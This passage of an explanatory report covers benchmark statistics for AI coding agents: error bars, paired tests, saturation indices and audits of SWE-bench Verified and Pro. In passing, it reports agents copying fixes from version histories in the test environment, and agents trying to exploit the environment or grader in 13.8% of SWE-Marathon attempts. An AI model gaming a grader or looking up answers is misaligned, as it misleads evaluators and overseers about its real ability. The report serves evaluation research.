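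Luck enters in two ways. The tasks are a sample of the many that the benchmark's developers could have chosen, and an agent might do better or worse on another sample. The agent's behaviour also varies from one rollout to the next. If it attempts each task once, a single formula covers both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score $s$ on $n$ tasks as

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}.$$

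A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 76.5% to 83.5%.

The difference between two scores includes the error in both. If each score has a standard error of 1.8 points, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt2\times1.8\approx2.5$ points. The difference must exceed $1.96\times2.5$, or about 5 points, to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the 3-point gap is not significant. A true difference of 5 points would reach significance only about half the time, and one of about 7 points would do so 80% of the time. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

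The formula holds only if the tasks are independent. Miller calculated standard errors for DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and found that accounting for the shared passages tripled them. SWE-bench takes all its tasks from 12 projects, so an agent that handles one project well could score higher on many tasks at once, and 1.8 points may be an underestimate.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the variation between rollouts in isolation. They ran three models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, ten times for each combination of settings, for a total of 60,000 rollouts. With identical settings, the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% in one scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs. The formula gives a total standard error of 1.9 points for such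 a score, so the agent's own variation made up roughly half of the variance.

Developers sometimes set the model's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it chooses each token, to zero to remove this variation. This didn't work in Bjarnason and colleagues' runs, partly because the software that runs the models isn't fully deterministic. It also changed what they were measuring, since one model's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Repeating the test is safer. In one of Miller's examples, where the tasks' pass rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a second attempt at each task cuts the variance by a third and four attempts cut it by half. More attempts can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the variance from the choice of tasks remains.

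### Comparing systems task by task

The 5-point threshold assumes the two scores came from different tests. When both agents attempt the same tasks, an unusually easy selection raises both scores, and a *paired* comparison cancels out that shared effect.

A paired comparison uses only the tasks on which the agents disagree. Say that the first agent alone solves $b$ tasks and the second alone solves $c$. If the agents are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and the difference between heads and tails in $b+c$ tosses has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{b+c}$. The gap is significant if

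$$|b-c|>1.96\sqrt{b+c}.$$

This is an approximate form of McNemar's test, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, applied to the public results of SWE-bench Verified. Agents ranked next to each other in the top thirty typically disagree on 61 tasks. The threshold is then $1.96\times\sqrt{61}\approx15.3$ tasks, or 3.1 points instead of 5. With that much disagreement, the difference between the agents that solved 400 and 385 tasks would fall just short of significance.

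Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that across more than 100,000 pairs of models, the standard error of a paired difference was usually about the same as that of one score. Readers who have only the published scores can therefore use the standard error of one score to estimate whether a gap between two systems is larger than noise. For scores near 80% on 500 tasks, the gap would need to be about 3.5 points to be significant at the 5% level.

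Repeated attempts help more in a paired comparison, because pairing removes much of the luck in the choice of tasks. Wang uses the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. For typical models that solve about half of them, the smallest significant difference is 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging over repeated attempts.

Even with paired comparisons, Liu and colleagues found no significant difference in any of the 29 pairs of neighbouring systems in the top thirty of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The typical gap between neighbours was one task. The top two systems each solved 396 tasks, 378 of them the same, so each solved 18 that the other did not. The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only the other 164 tasks could separate any of them.

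Liu and colleagues ran the same test on the full SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks and agent scores ranging from 0.2% to 52.6%. The test separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs, so the method can find differences when a benchmark is large and the systems are far apart. SWE-bench Verified also looks unusually bad at separating systems compared with some other leaderboards. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) could not reliably separate four of the nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The number rose to six after allowing for similarities between questions on the same subject.

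Dropping the tasks that every system passes or every system fails can spread out the scores without making the differences between systems significant. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty systems on the 209 tasks that still divided the top twenty, the spread of scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but still no neighbouring pair differed significantly. The paired test had already ignored the other tasks, so removing them widened the spread without changing the test's results.

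Adding more tasks of the same kind is also unlikely to separate the top agents. Liu and colleagues estimate that it would take about 26,000 tasks to separate a typical pair of neighbours near the top, excluding exact ties, because the tasks on which the two disagree favour each agent almost equally often. If 60% of the disagreements favoured one agent, about 900 tasks would be enough for a pair that disagrees on 11% of tasks. New tasks are therefore worth adding if the better agent is usually the one that succeeds when only one of them does.

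### How much each task tells you

Item response theory, which comes from the study of human examinations, estimates the value of each task separately. It gives a system an ability $\theta$ and a task a difficulty $b$ and a discrimination $a$. In the common two-parameter version, the system passes the task with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

When ability equals difficulty, $p$ is one half. The discrimination $a$ describes how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability around that point. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives the *information* that the task provides about the system's ability:

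$$I=a^2\,p(1-p).$$

The second factor, $p(1-p)$, is the same variance that determines the training signal. If tasks discriminate equally well, one that a system passes half the time gives about as much information about that system as five tasks it passes 95% of the time, or 25 it passes 99% of the time. A task that all systems always pass, or all always fail, has no value for training or ranking.

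The first factor accounts for tasks whose results depend on chance. On such a task, $p$ may be one half for every agent, but $a$ is close to zero, so the information is also close to zero.

The standard error of an agent's estimated ability is one divided by the square root of the total information from all the tasks. Liu and colleagues fitted the model to the results of 134 agents on SWE-bench Verified. The total information was 278 for a middling agent and 118 for one at the level of the top ten, so the standard error was about 50% larger at the top, where people most want to know the order.

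They also found that the tasks on which the top ten all agreed had higher average discrimination, 2.52, than the tasks that still divided them, 1.82. This can happen because a task with higher discrimination has a steeper curve, which flattens out sooner. Doubling the discrimination $a$ quadruples the information for a system whose ability matches the task's difficulty. For a system three units above that difficulty, doubling $a$ from 1 to 2 raises the chance of passing from 95% to 99.8% and cuts the information by almost four fifths. A task that cleanly separated the agents of 2023 from those of 2025 may therefore give no information about the differences among the agents of 2025.

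*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) points out that if a task happens to divide the tested systems perfectly into stronger and weaker ones, the fitted $a$ grows without limit. Liu and colleagues therefore capped it at 4. The model also requires a system with higher $\theta$ to have a better chance on every task, so it can't represent two agents that are each better at different tasks (*Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, 2026).

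### An index of saturation

Item response theory and paired tests need results for every task, which many leaderboards don't publish. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, propose an index that needs only the scores and the number of tasks. It compares the gap between the first and fifth systems with the standard error of that gap:

$$S=e^{-R^2},\qquad R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}_\Delta},\qquad \mathrm{SE}_\Delta=\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}.$$

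$S$ is 1 when the top five systems have the same score and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call a value of 0.9 or more very high saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 high, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 low, and below 0.01 very low.

The result depends heavily on $n_{\text{eff}}$, the "effective" number of tasks, which by default is the square root of the actual number. Suppose the top system scores 80% and the fifth 77% on 500 tasks, which gives a default $n_{\text{eff}}$ of about 22.

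| Tasks counted | Standard error of the gap | $R$ | $S$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{500}\approx22$ | 12.3 points | 0.24 | 0.94 | very high |
| 500 | 2.6 points | 1.16 | 0.26 | low |

The same scores thus get opposite labels. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root because the benchmarks they study range from a few dozen tasks to hundreds of thousands, and the largest would otherwise almost never appear saturated. That is a reason to use it when comparing very different benchmarks, but it has no basis in sampling theory and greatly overstates the error.

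On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, $R$ depends heavily on how many questions are counted. The first and fifth models were 11.4 points apart, but $R$ was only 1.23, below the study's threshold of 1.96 for a statistical difference. If all 2,500 questions were counted, $R$ would be about 8.7.

When Akhtar and colleagues tested their choices by recalculating the index with the full number of tasks, the benchmarks stayed in largely the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% kept the same label. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for concluding that any one of them no longer separates systems.

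### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark *saturated* only if the leading systems are statistically tied and also close to the highest score that anyone could achieve. If they are tied at a lower level, the benchmark has *stagnated*, and a better model might still score higher.

MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fits the first description: its top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. LiveBench, a regularly updated set of questions, had an even higher index, 0.99, but its leaders were tied at about 79%. In slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of the puzzle test ARC-AGI as an example of stagnation that could end with a breakthrough in model design. The index can't distinguish the two conditions because it uses the best score so far as its estimate of the ceiling, so someone has to examine the tasks that remain unsolved.

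For SWE-bench Verified, Dong, Zhan and Hu argue that the tie isn't due to a ceiling, because the top ten agents together solve 91% of the tasks while each solves less than 80%. That gap probably overstates the room left for improvement, because ten agents get ten chances at each task, and even a single agent does much better with several chances. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks on a first attempt and 76.2% within five. The grader also probably accepted some incorrect solutions that count toward the 91%.

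The tasks that no agent solves can also help show whether a test still separates systems. Before any of these agents existed, human developers estimated how long each fix would take. Liu and colleagues report that the developers expected a fix to take under 15 minutes for 49% of the 285 tasks that all of the top ten agents solved, but for only 14% of the 51 that none of them solved. The unsolved tasks therefore tend to be harder, but a hard task can also have faulty tests, and we can't tell from the estimates how many of the 51 an agent could ever pass.

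### Sixty benchmarks compared

Akhtar and colleagues calculated their saturation index for 60 text-based benchmarks, most of which developers regularly include in their reports on new models. Saturation was high or very high in 29 of them, and very high in 14. When they analyzed the benchmarks' properties together, age and number of tasks had the most consistent effects. Older benchmarks were more saturated, and those with more tasks were less saturated.

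Saturation was more common among older benchmarks, but the trend was not statistically significant. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because for the same scores a larger benchmark has a smaller standard error, a larger $R$ and therefore a lower $S$. Larger tests do measure more precisely, but the index can't provide independent evidence of this because its formula includes the number of tasks.

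Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks appeared less saturated than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average, which could explain the difference. Expert-written benchmarks, however, were less saturated than others of similar age.

Surprisingly, keeping the test questions private didn't seem to slow saturation. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show whether privacy makes a difference. A private test could also keep its questions out of training data, which is the main purpose of privacy, and still saturate because models really have improved. The study also had to rely on public leaderboards, some out of date, and only a handful of its benchmarks test agents.

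### Tiers on three agent leaderboards

Dong, Zhan and Hu examined three agent benchmarks more closely: SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified (a repaired version of OSWorld) and Terminal-Bench 2.0 (a set of command-line tasks). They sorted each top ten into *tiers* by going down the ranking and starting a new tier whenever an agent was significantly worse than the top agent in the current tier. A top ten contains 45 pairs, so some would look different by chance. They therefore set a stricter threshold that keeps the chance of any false split at about 5%.

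The top ten agents formed one tier on SWE-bench Verified, one on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and two on OSWorld-Verified, where only seven agents had results for each task. No two agents next to each other in the rankings differed significantly on any of the three benchmarks. In September 2024, the top ten scores on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers, but two years later the top ten spanned only 3.6 points.

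The method can find real differences. On SWE-bench Verified, it has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 6.3 points, and it sorted ten real entries spaced 5.7 points apart into ten separate tiers. But the largest gap between neighbours in the current top ten is 1.4 points.

Tier boundaries depend on the statistical rule used. Among the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified, Liu and colleagues put 8 in the first tier without a correction for multiple comparisons and 19 with one. Dong, Zhan and Hu's method put 23 in the first tier. An agent's place in that tier means only that the statistical test failed to separate it from the leader, and the two could still differ by several points.

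Grading errors add to the uncertainty. Another research team wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and used them to recheck the top thirty agents' successful fixes. According to Dong, Zhan and Hu, these tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passes. At that rate, an agent with a reported score of 78% would have a true score of about 64%.

The share ranged from 10.8% to 23.2% across agents, and after allowing for chance the agents' true rates still varied by about 2 points. The scores of agents next to each other in the ranking typically differ by only 0.2 to 0.4 points. Correcting the verdicts reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that weren't exactly tied, but deleting the same share of each agent's passes at random also reversed about eight. Evidently, any change of this size would reorder many neighbouring agents.

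Better grading did separate agents higher up, where the corrected verdicts shrank the first tier of the top thirty from 23 agents to five. However, this analysis assumes the stronger tests are correct, and they may reject some good fixes too. Dong, Zhan and Hu recommend publishing tiers instead of ranks, improving the graders, adding more tasks or attempts, and scoring how good a passing solution is.

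### Benchmarks that repeat one another

If one benchmark can't separate two systems, another might, but how much it adds depends on whether it measures something different. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, tested eight models on 54 benchmarks containing 6,627 tasks in total. They ran each model in a shared scaffold and in its own developer's scaffold. Each of the 16 combinations attempted every task three times.

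The best systems now score above 90% on 13 of the benchmarks. All 16 combinations got the same score on 731 tasks (11%), so those tasks did not help tell them apart.

Models that scored well on one benchmark tended to score well on the others. When all the models used the shared scaffold, a single factor accounted for 74% of the variation in scores. When the developers' own scaffolds were included, it accounted for 67%, and a second factor, which separated the two kinds of scaffold, accounted for another 10%. The common factor may be weakening as models specialise. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that it explained 92% of the variation on four older benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards. The later group had only four models, too few for a firm conclusion.

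To see how many benchmarks a tester needs, Shi, Lin and colleagues started with the benchmark whose rankings agreed least with the others, then repeatedly added the least similar one remaining. After they had chosen 12, every remaining benchmark had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one already chosen. SWE-bench Verified came thirteenth, making it the first redundant benchmark. Difficulty had little effect on the selection, and the 12 included both hard and easy benchmarks.

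A low correlation can mean that a benchmark measures a distinct skill or that its scores are mostly noise. The first benchmark chosen, CodePDE, has five tasks, and another of the 12 has eight. Such small tests would correlate poorly with any other ranking even if they measured the same ability. Before treating 12 as the number of separate skills, one would want to know how consistent each benchmark's results are when the test is repeated.

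Tasks within a benchmark overlap as well. Shi, Lin and colleagues found that three well-chosen tasks from a benchmark ranked the 16 combinations almost as the full benchmark did, with an average correlation of 0.92. But they chose these tasks after seeing the scores, so the same three might do worse with new models. The models also ranged from the small GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, then one of the strongest available. A few tasks can rank systems that differ this much, but not systems next to each other in a top ten.

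## How two coding benchmarks were audited and withdrawn

A benchmark can also become unreliable because its tasks are faulty or because models have been trained on the answers. OpenAI gave both reasons in February 2026, when it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. Less than five months later, it retracted that recommendation. Some other developers still use both benchmarks.

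### From 2,294 tasks to 500

Jimenez and colleagues tested models on the original SWE-bench in 2023, and the best, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. They expected that they could add tasks indefinitely, since programmers keep fixing bugs and a model can't have seen fixes newer than its training data. They also checked whether models did better on older tasks, which might be a sign that the models remembered the fixes from training. When given the files that needed changing, Claude 2 solved 4.9% of tasks from before 2023 and 4.2% of later ones. With so few tasks solved, this check could only have detected a large difference.

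Some of the tasks were nearly impossible. In one, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reports that a function ignores one of its settings. The hidden test requires a warning with the exact wording that the maintainers had agreed on in a discussion the agent never sees.

In 2024, OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of the tasks for problems like this. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for the vagueness of its description and for the risk that its tests would reject a valid solution. OpenAI excluded a task if any one of them gave it a 2 or 3. They flagged the descriptions of 38.3% of the tasks and the tests of 61.1%, and the screening removed 68.3% in all. OpenAI drew the 500 tasks in Verified from the rest, keeping as many long tasks as it could and choosing the others at random. Even so, the reviewers estimated that only 45 of the 500 would take a developer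 more than an hour, and that 196 would take less than 15 minutes.

GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, solved 33.2% of Verified, compared with 16% of the full benchmark. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks estimated to take similar amounts of time, which suggests that the screening had removed impossible tasks. OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks.

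### The audit of Verified

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. To find out whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 82 of these tasks (59.4%) had serious flaws.

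In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too strict. One such task concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. According to the bug report, the diagrams should include type hints, which are notes that state what kind of value a variable holds. The maintainers happened to add a function called `get_annotation` in their fix, and their tests import it by name. The bug report never mentions this name, so an agent can solve the problem without using it and still fail as soon as the tests load.

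In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. For example, SymPy's maintainers fixed three problems with the function `nthroot_mod` in a single change. The description in Verified covers only one of them, a missing solution when one number divides another. The tests cover all three, so models often made the fix they were asked for and still failed. Another 5.1% of the audited tasks had miscellaneous faults.

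The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. Faulty tests cause failures, so a sample of failures will contain an unusually large share of faulty tasks. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500. The true share could be higher, because the audit left out the other 362 tasks, which would include most of the tasks with overly lenient tests.

Scores kept rising past the plateau near 80%. A table in R&D World (2026) lists 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5, while the top agents on the public leaderboard are statistically tied just below 80%. If no agent could pass any of the 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, which would explain the plateau but not these two scores. If Mythos 5's score covers all 500 tasks, the model must have passed at least 59 of the 82. Either many of those tasks were solvable after all, or the model had information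 that the tasks didn't include.

### What the models remembered

OpenAI had already seen signs of such knowledge in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 percentage points on the benchmark. The tests for one of these tasks, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1.

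To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in Verified. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's number, description, fix and tests, and 15 turns to draw out details. GPT-5 could change its approach after each reply or write the opening words of the other model's answer. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer itself.

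All three models reproduced parts of the benchmark:

- GPT-5.2, given a task number and part of a sentence from the bug report, wrote the condition that the fix had added and named the right function.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment in the astronomy library Astropy that the fix had deleted.
- Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task number, described the bug and wrote out the corrected rule for valid usernames.

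Each model had therefore seen at least some of the tasks in training. But OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model could recall, and a model that can reproduce a fix when questioned may not use that memory when repairing the bug. The probe supports the decision to distrust small score differences on Verified, but it doesn't establish OpenAI's stronger claim that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real programming ability.

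In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how common such memories are. They revealed each bug report to a model piece by piece, without any code, and people judged whether the replies contained details that the model hadn't been given. Every model showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled parts of the fix or details of the tests on more than 18%.

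The first of these figures includes cases where the model only named the right file, which it can sometimes work out from the bug report. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models named the right file for up to 76% of SWE-bench tasks, but also for up to 53% of tasks from other repositories.

Chen and colleagues then disguised the repositories to test whether familiarity raises scores. A translation layer replaced the names of files, functions and classes with invented ones in what the agent saw, so that `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, and converted the agent's commands back to the real names. The researchers also paraphrased the bug reports, reordered functions within files and rewrote the code around the bug without changing what that code did. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

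| Model | Original | New names only | Full disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% |

The Gemini model attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, which may be why it lost the most. Paraphrasing the bug reports had almost no effect. In the two models for which Chen and colleagues give a breakdown, finding and reading code accounted for more than 80% of the extra actions under the full disguise. On one Django bug, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

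These losses of 6 to 14 points don't directly measure how much memorised answers inflate scores, because the disguise also keeps models from using general knowledge of Django, which is useful in real work. A name like `LedgerSuite` could mislead a human programmer too. To check whether the disguise makes tasks harder in itself, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks newer than the model. It solved 17.27% of them both with and without the disguise.

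That is only 19 tasks, however. If the disguise had cut this pass rate by about a quarter, as it did on Verified, the model would have solved four or five fewer, a difference that could easily be due to luck. Familiarity probably raises scores on Verified, but nobody has separated the effect of remembering answers from that of ordinary knowledge of popular software.

*Cross-Context Verification* cites a 2024 study which found that, for 32.67% of successful SWE-bench fixes, the solution was already in the bug report or its comments. A model could have copied these solutions even if it had never seen SWE-bench in training.

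### The rise of SWE-bench Pro

The data company Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories and two defences against contamination. The first was to take public code only from projects with *copyleft* licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. The team expected this to discourage companies from training on the code, though nothing prevents them from downloading it. The second was to make only 731 of the tasks public. Another 858 are private, and 276 come from the proprietary code of start-ups.

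The tasks are also larger. Reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across 4.1 files, compared with 33 lines across 1.7 files in the original SWE-bench. In SWE-bench Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks require changing only one or two lines.

To avoid problems like the one with `get_annotation`, people added a list of requirements to each task, along with the names of any new functions the tests would call. When Deng and colleagues removed these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. They attribute the drop to tests that reject valid alternatives. But detailed requirements also tell an agent what to build, so some of the drop may be because the tasks became harder.

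OpenAI had already found some contamination in the public tasks when it recommended them in February 2026. The cases were rarer and less serious than on Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

By then, scores on Pro were rising fast. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an increase from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but the low starting figure exaggerates the gain. It comes from GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, limited to 50 turns and two dollars per task. In Deng and colleagues' main results, GPT-5 at high effort solved 41.8% of tasks, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 43.6%. Measured from 43.6%, the increase is 37 points instead of 57.

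Much of it also came before OpenAI's recommendation. GPT-5.2-Codex reached 56.4% in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex advances software engineering with better reasoning and context understanding* (2025). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share a base model, reached about 80% in June 2026.

### The audit of Pro

The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026. An automated filter had screened the instructions, tests and model attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. OpenAI then conducted two reviews of the flagged tasks. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the repositories, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers examined each task.

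| | Verified | Pro, public tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed in depth | 138 | 286 |
| How OpenAI chose them | o3 often failed | automated filter |
| Judged flawed | 82 | 200 by agents and researcher, 249 by engineers |
| Share of reviewed tasks | 59.4% | 69.9% and 87.1% |
| Share of the whole set | 16.4% | 27.4% and 34.1% |

OpenAI's publicised figures, 59.4% for Verified and about 30% for Pro, therefore have different denominators, and Pro has the larger share of faulty tasks when both are measured against the whole set. The audits also looked for somewhat different faults. The Pro audit counted tests so lenient that incomplete solutions pass, which an audit of failed tasks would mostly miss. Engineers judged this the main fault in 9.4% of the public tasks, and the agent review did so in 4.1%. The two reviews weren't fully independent, because the engineers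 could consult the filter's analysis after forming a first opinion.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the book catalogue Open Library in which the instructions specify one space but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

If no agent could pass the 200 tasks in the lower count, the highest possible score would be 72.6%. A model that scored 80.3% therefore passed at least 56 of them. About 30 of the 200 have lenient tests, so the model must have passed at least 26 tasks with some other fault. It may have guessed, remembered or looked up the missing details.

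The testing company Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models had copied solutions from the projects' version histories, which were available inside the environment. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) still reported a Pro score in August, but used an environment altered so that agents couldn't find the answers this way.

Replacing Pro with another test, DeepSWE, changed the index's rankings. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

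OpenAI had a commercial interest in the outcome. It retracted its recommendation the week it launched GPT-5.6 Sol, when GPT-5.5 trailed Anthropic's best model on Pro by more than 20 points. But Artificial Analysis had already rejected the test, and anyone can check the faults in the public tasks.

### Training on lookalike tasks

A laboratory can also raise its score without seeing any of a benchmark's answers, by training on tasks that resemble those in the test. Scale AI, which made Pro, sells such tasks. Its catalogue, *Frontier Training Data. Ready Today*, offers sets called SWEAP Pro, SWE Atlas and Terminal Bench, the last two named after public benchmarks. The catalogue describes its data as "kept separate from benchmark test sets". Scale AI states openly that another product is partly for "hillclimbing" (steadily raising scores) on its own benchmark of freelance work.

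If the sets really are separate, training on them leaks no solutions, and a probe like OpenAI's would find none. The model may well get better at fixing bugs in unfamiliar code, which is what the benchmark is meant to measure. It could also learn habits that help only in this format, such as treating the list of requirements as a guide to the hidden tests. Its score would then rise more than its ability to do other programming work.

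Training models on tasks similar to a benchmark's is as old as SWE-bench, which came with a training set of such tasks. Nobody has published an estimate of how much this practice contributed to the rise in scores on SWE-bench Pro. Deng and colleagues set aside the 858 private tasks in Pro to detect overfitting to the public ones. A model that had memorised public answers should do worse on the private set, but a model trained on similar tasks could do well on both sets because they share a format. Detecting that kind of training would require programming tasks in a different format.

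### The tests in use now

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, include 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 74.1% on DeepSWE v1.1, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic still included Verified and Pro in its June results. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), the release notes for Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.7 describe screening both benchmarks for tasks the model seemed to have memorised and excluding them from the main scores.

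DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, has 113 tasks in five programming languages. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* explains that people write its problems and tests for real repositories instead of taking them from past fixes, so there is no published fix for a model to remember. One task is to let a small programming language use a step size when selecting items from a list. DeepSWE's prompts are shorter than those in Pro, and its solutions are about 5.5 times as long.

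In mid-2026, scores on DeepSWE ranged from 5% to 70%. The AI tools company Vellum reported that by September several models were near 74%, with overlapping margins of error. Vellum also noted that OpenAI's comparison used a low score for a rival model. With 113 tasks, a score of 74% has a standard error of about 4 points, far more than the 1.4 points by which Astra beat its predecessor. Artificial Analysis replaced DeepSWE in October, four months after adopting it.

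As of November, Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists three tests:

- *FrontierCode-AA 2.0* has 132 unpublished tasks and grades whether a project's maintainer would merge the change. Failing any essential check scores zero, and passing them all scores between 70% and 100%.
- *Terminal-Bench 4.1* has 66 command-line tasks in fields such as machine learning and security.
- *SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA* asks 124 questions about how a repository works, and a language model grades the answers against 1,306 criteria.

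Each of these tests has had problems of its own. The coding-tool company Kilo pointed out that OpenAI ran Astra on an earlier version of FrontierCode with an instruction to avoid excessive test files and unrelated clean-up, so Astra's score may not be comparable with others. Agents also have internet access during FrontierCode, and Artificial Analysis gives zero to any attempt that looks up the project's actual fix. Terminal-Bench 4.1 corrected graders that had rejected valid solutions in version 4.0, and separated the agent's code from the grading process. Artificial Analysis reworded 127 of the criteria in SWE-Atlas-QnA to make the verdicts more consistent. None of the three tests in Artificial Analysis's May 2026 index is still there in its original form.

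Researchers have also built much larger tasks. In ProgramBench, which the SWE-bench team released in May 2026, an agent can run each of 200 existing programs and has to write new code that behaves the same way. In the mid-2026 results, no model had passed all the tests for any program. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for only 3% of the programs. Most models didn't reach 95% on any program, so the benchmark couldn't tell those models apart.

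*SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 tasks, so each counts for five percentage points of the score. An attempt takes an average of 27 million tokens. Current agents solve fewer than 30% of the tasks, and in 13.8% of attempts they try to exploit the environment or the grader.

Larger tasks don't solve the problem of memorization if the finished code is public. *E2E-SWE* (2026) has agents build a whole codebase from a specification, then compares every sequence of 12 consecutive tokens in their code with the original. For Claude Fable 5, more than half of these sequences matched on 30 tasks, with a high of 98% on one task. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 had similar results, while eight other models didn't exceed half on any task.

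## Getting more information from tasks that models already pass

When a laboratory moves to a new benchmark, its new models become harder to compare with its old ones. Dong, Zhan and Hu examined the reports that seven laboratories published with 57 flagship models from 2024 to 2026. Only a third of a report's agent results were comparable with those for the same laboratory's previous flagship. For the rest, the laboratory had used a different benchmark, version, set of tasks or scaffold.

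In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call the habit of replacing saturated benchmarks "retire-and-replace" and argue that it wastes information. Two agents with the same accuracy may still differ in what they cost, how consistently they succeed and how much they help the people who work with them. A pass also doesn't show how good the solution was.

### Scoring how good a passing solution is

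In one task from Terminal-Bench 2.0, the agent has to speed up a slow database query. The test times the agent's query, compares the time with a threshold and throws the number away, so a query that barely qualifies scores the same as one that runs ten times faster. Dong, Zhan and Hu propose keeping the number. Their score for one attempt is

$$s=G\cdot\min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right).$$

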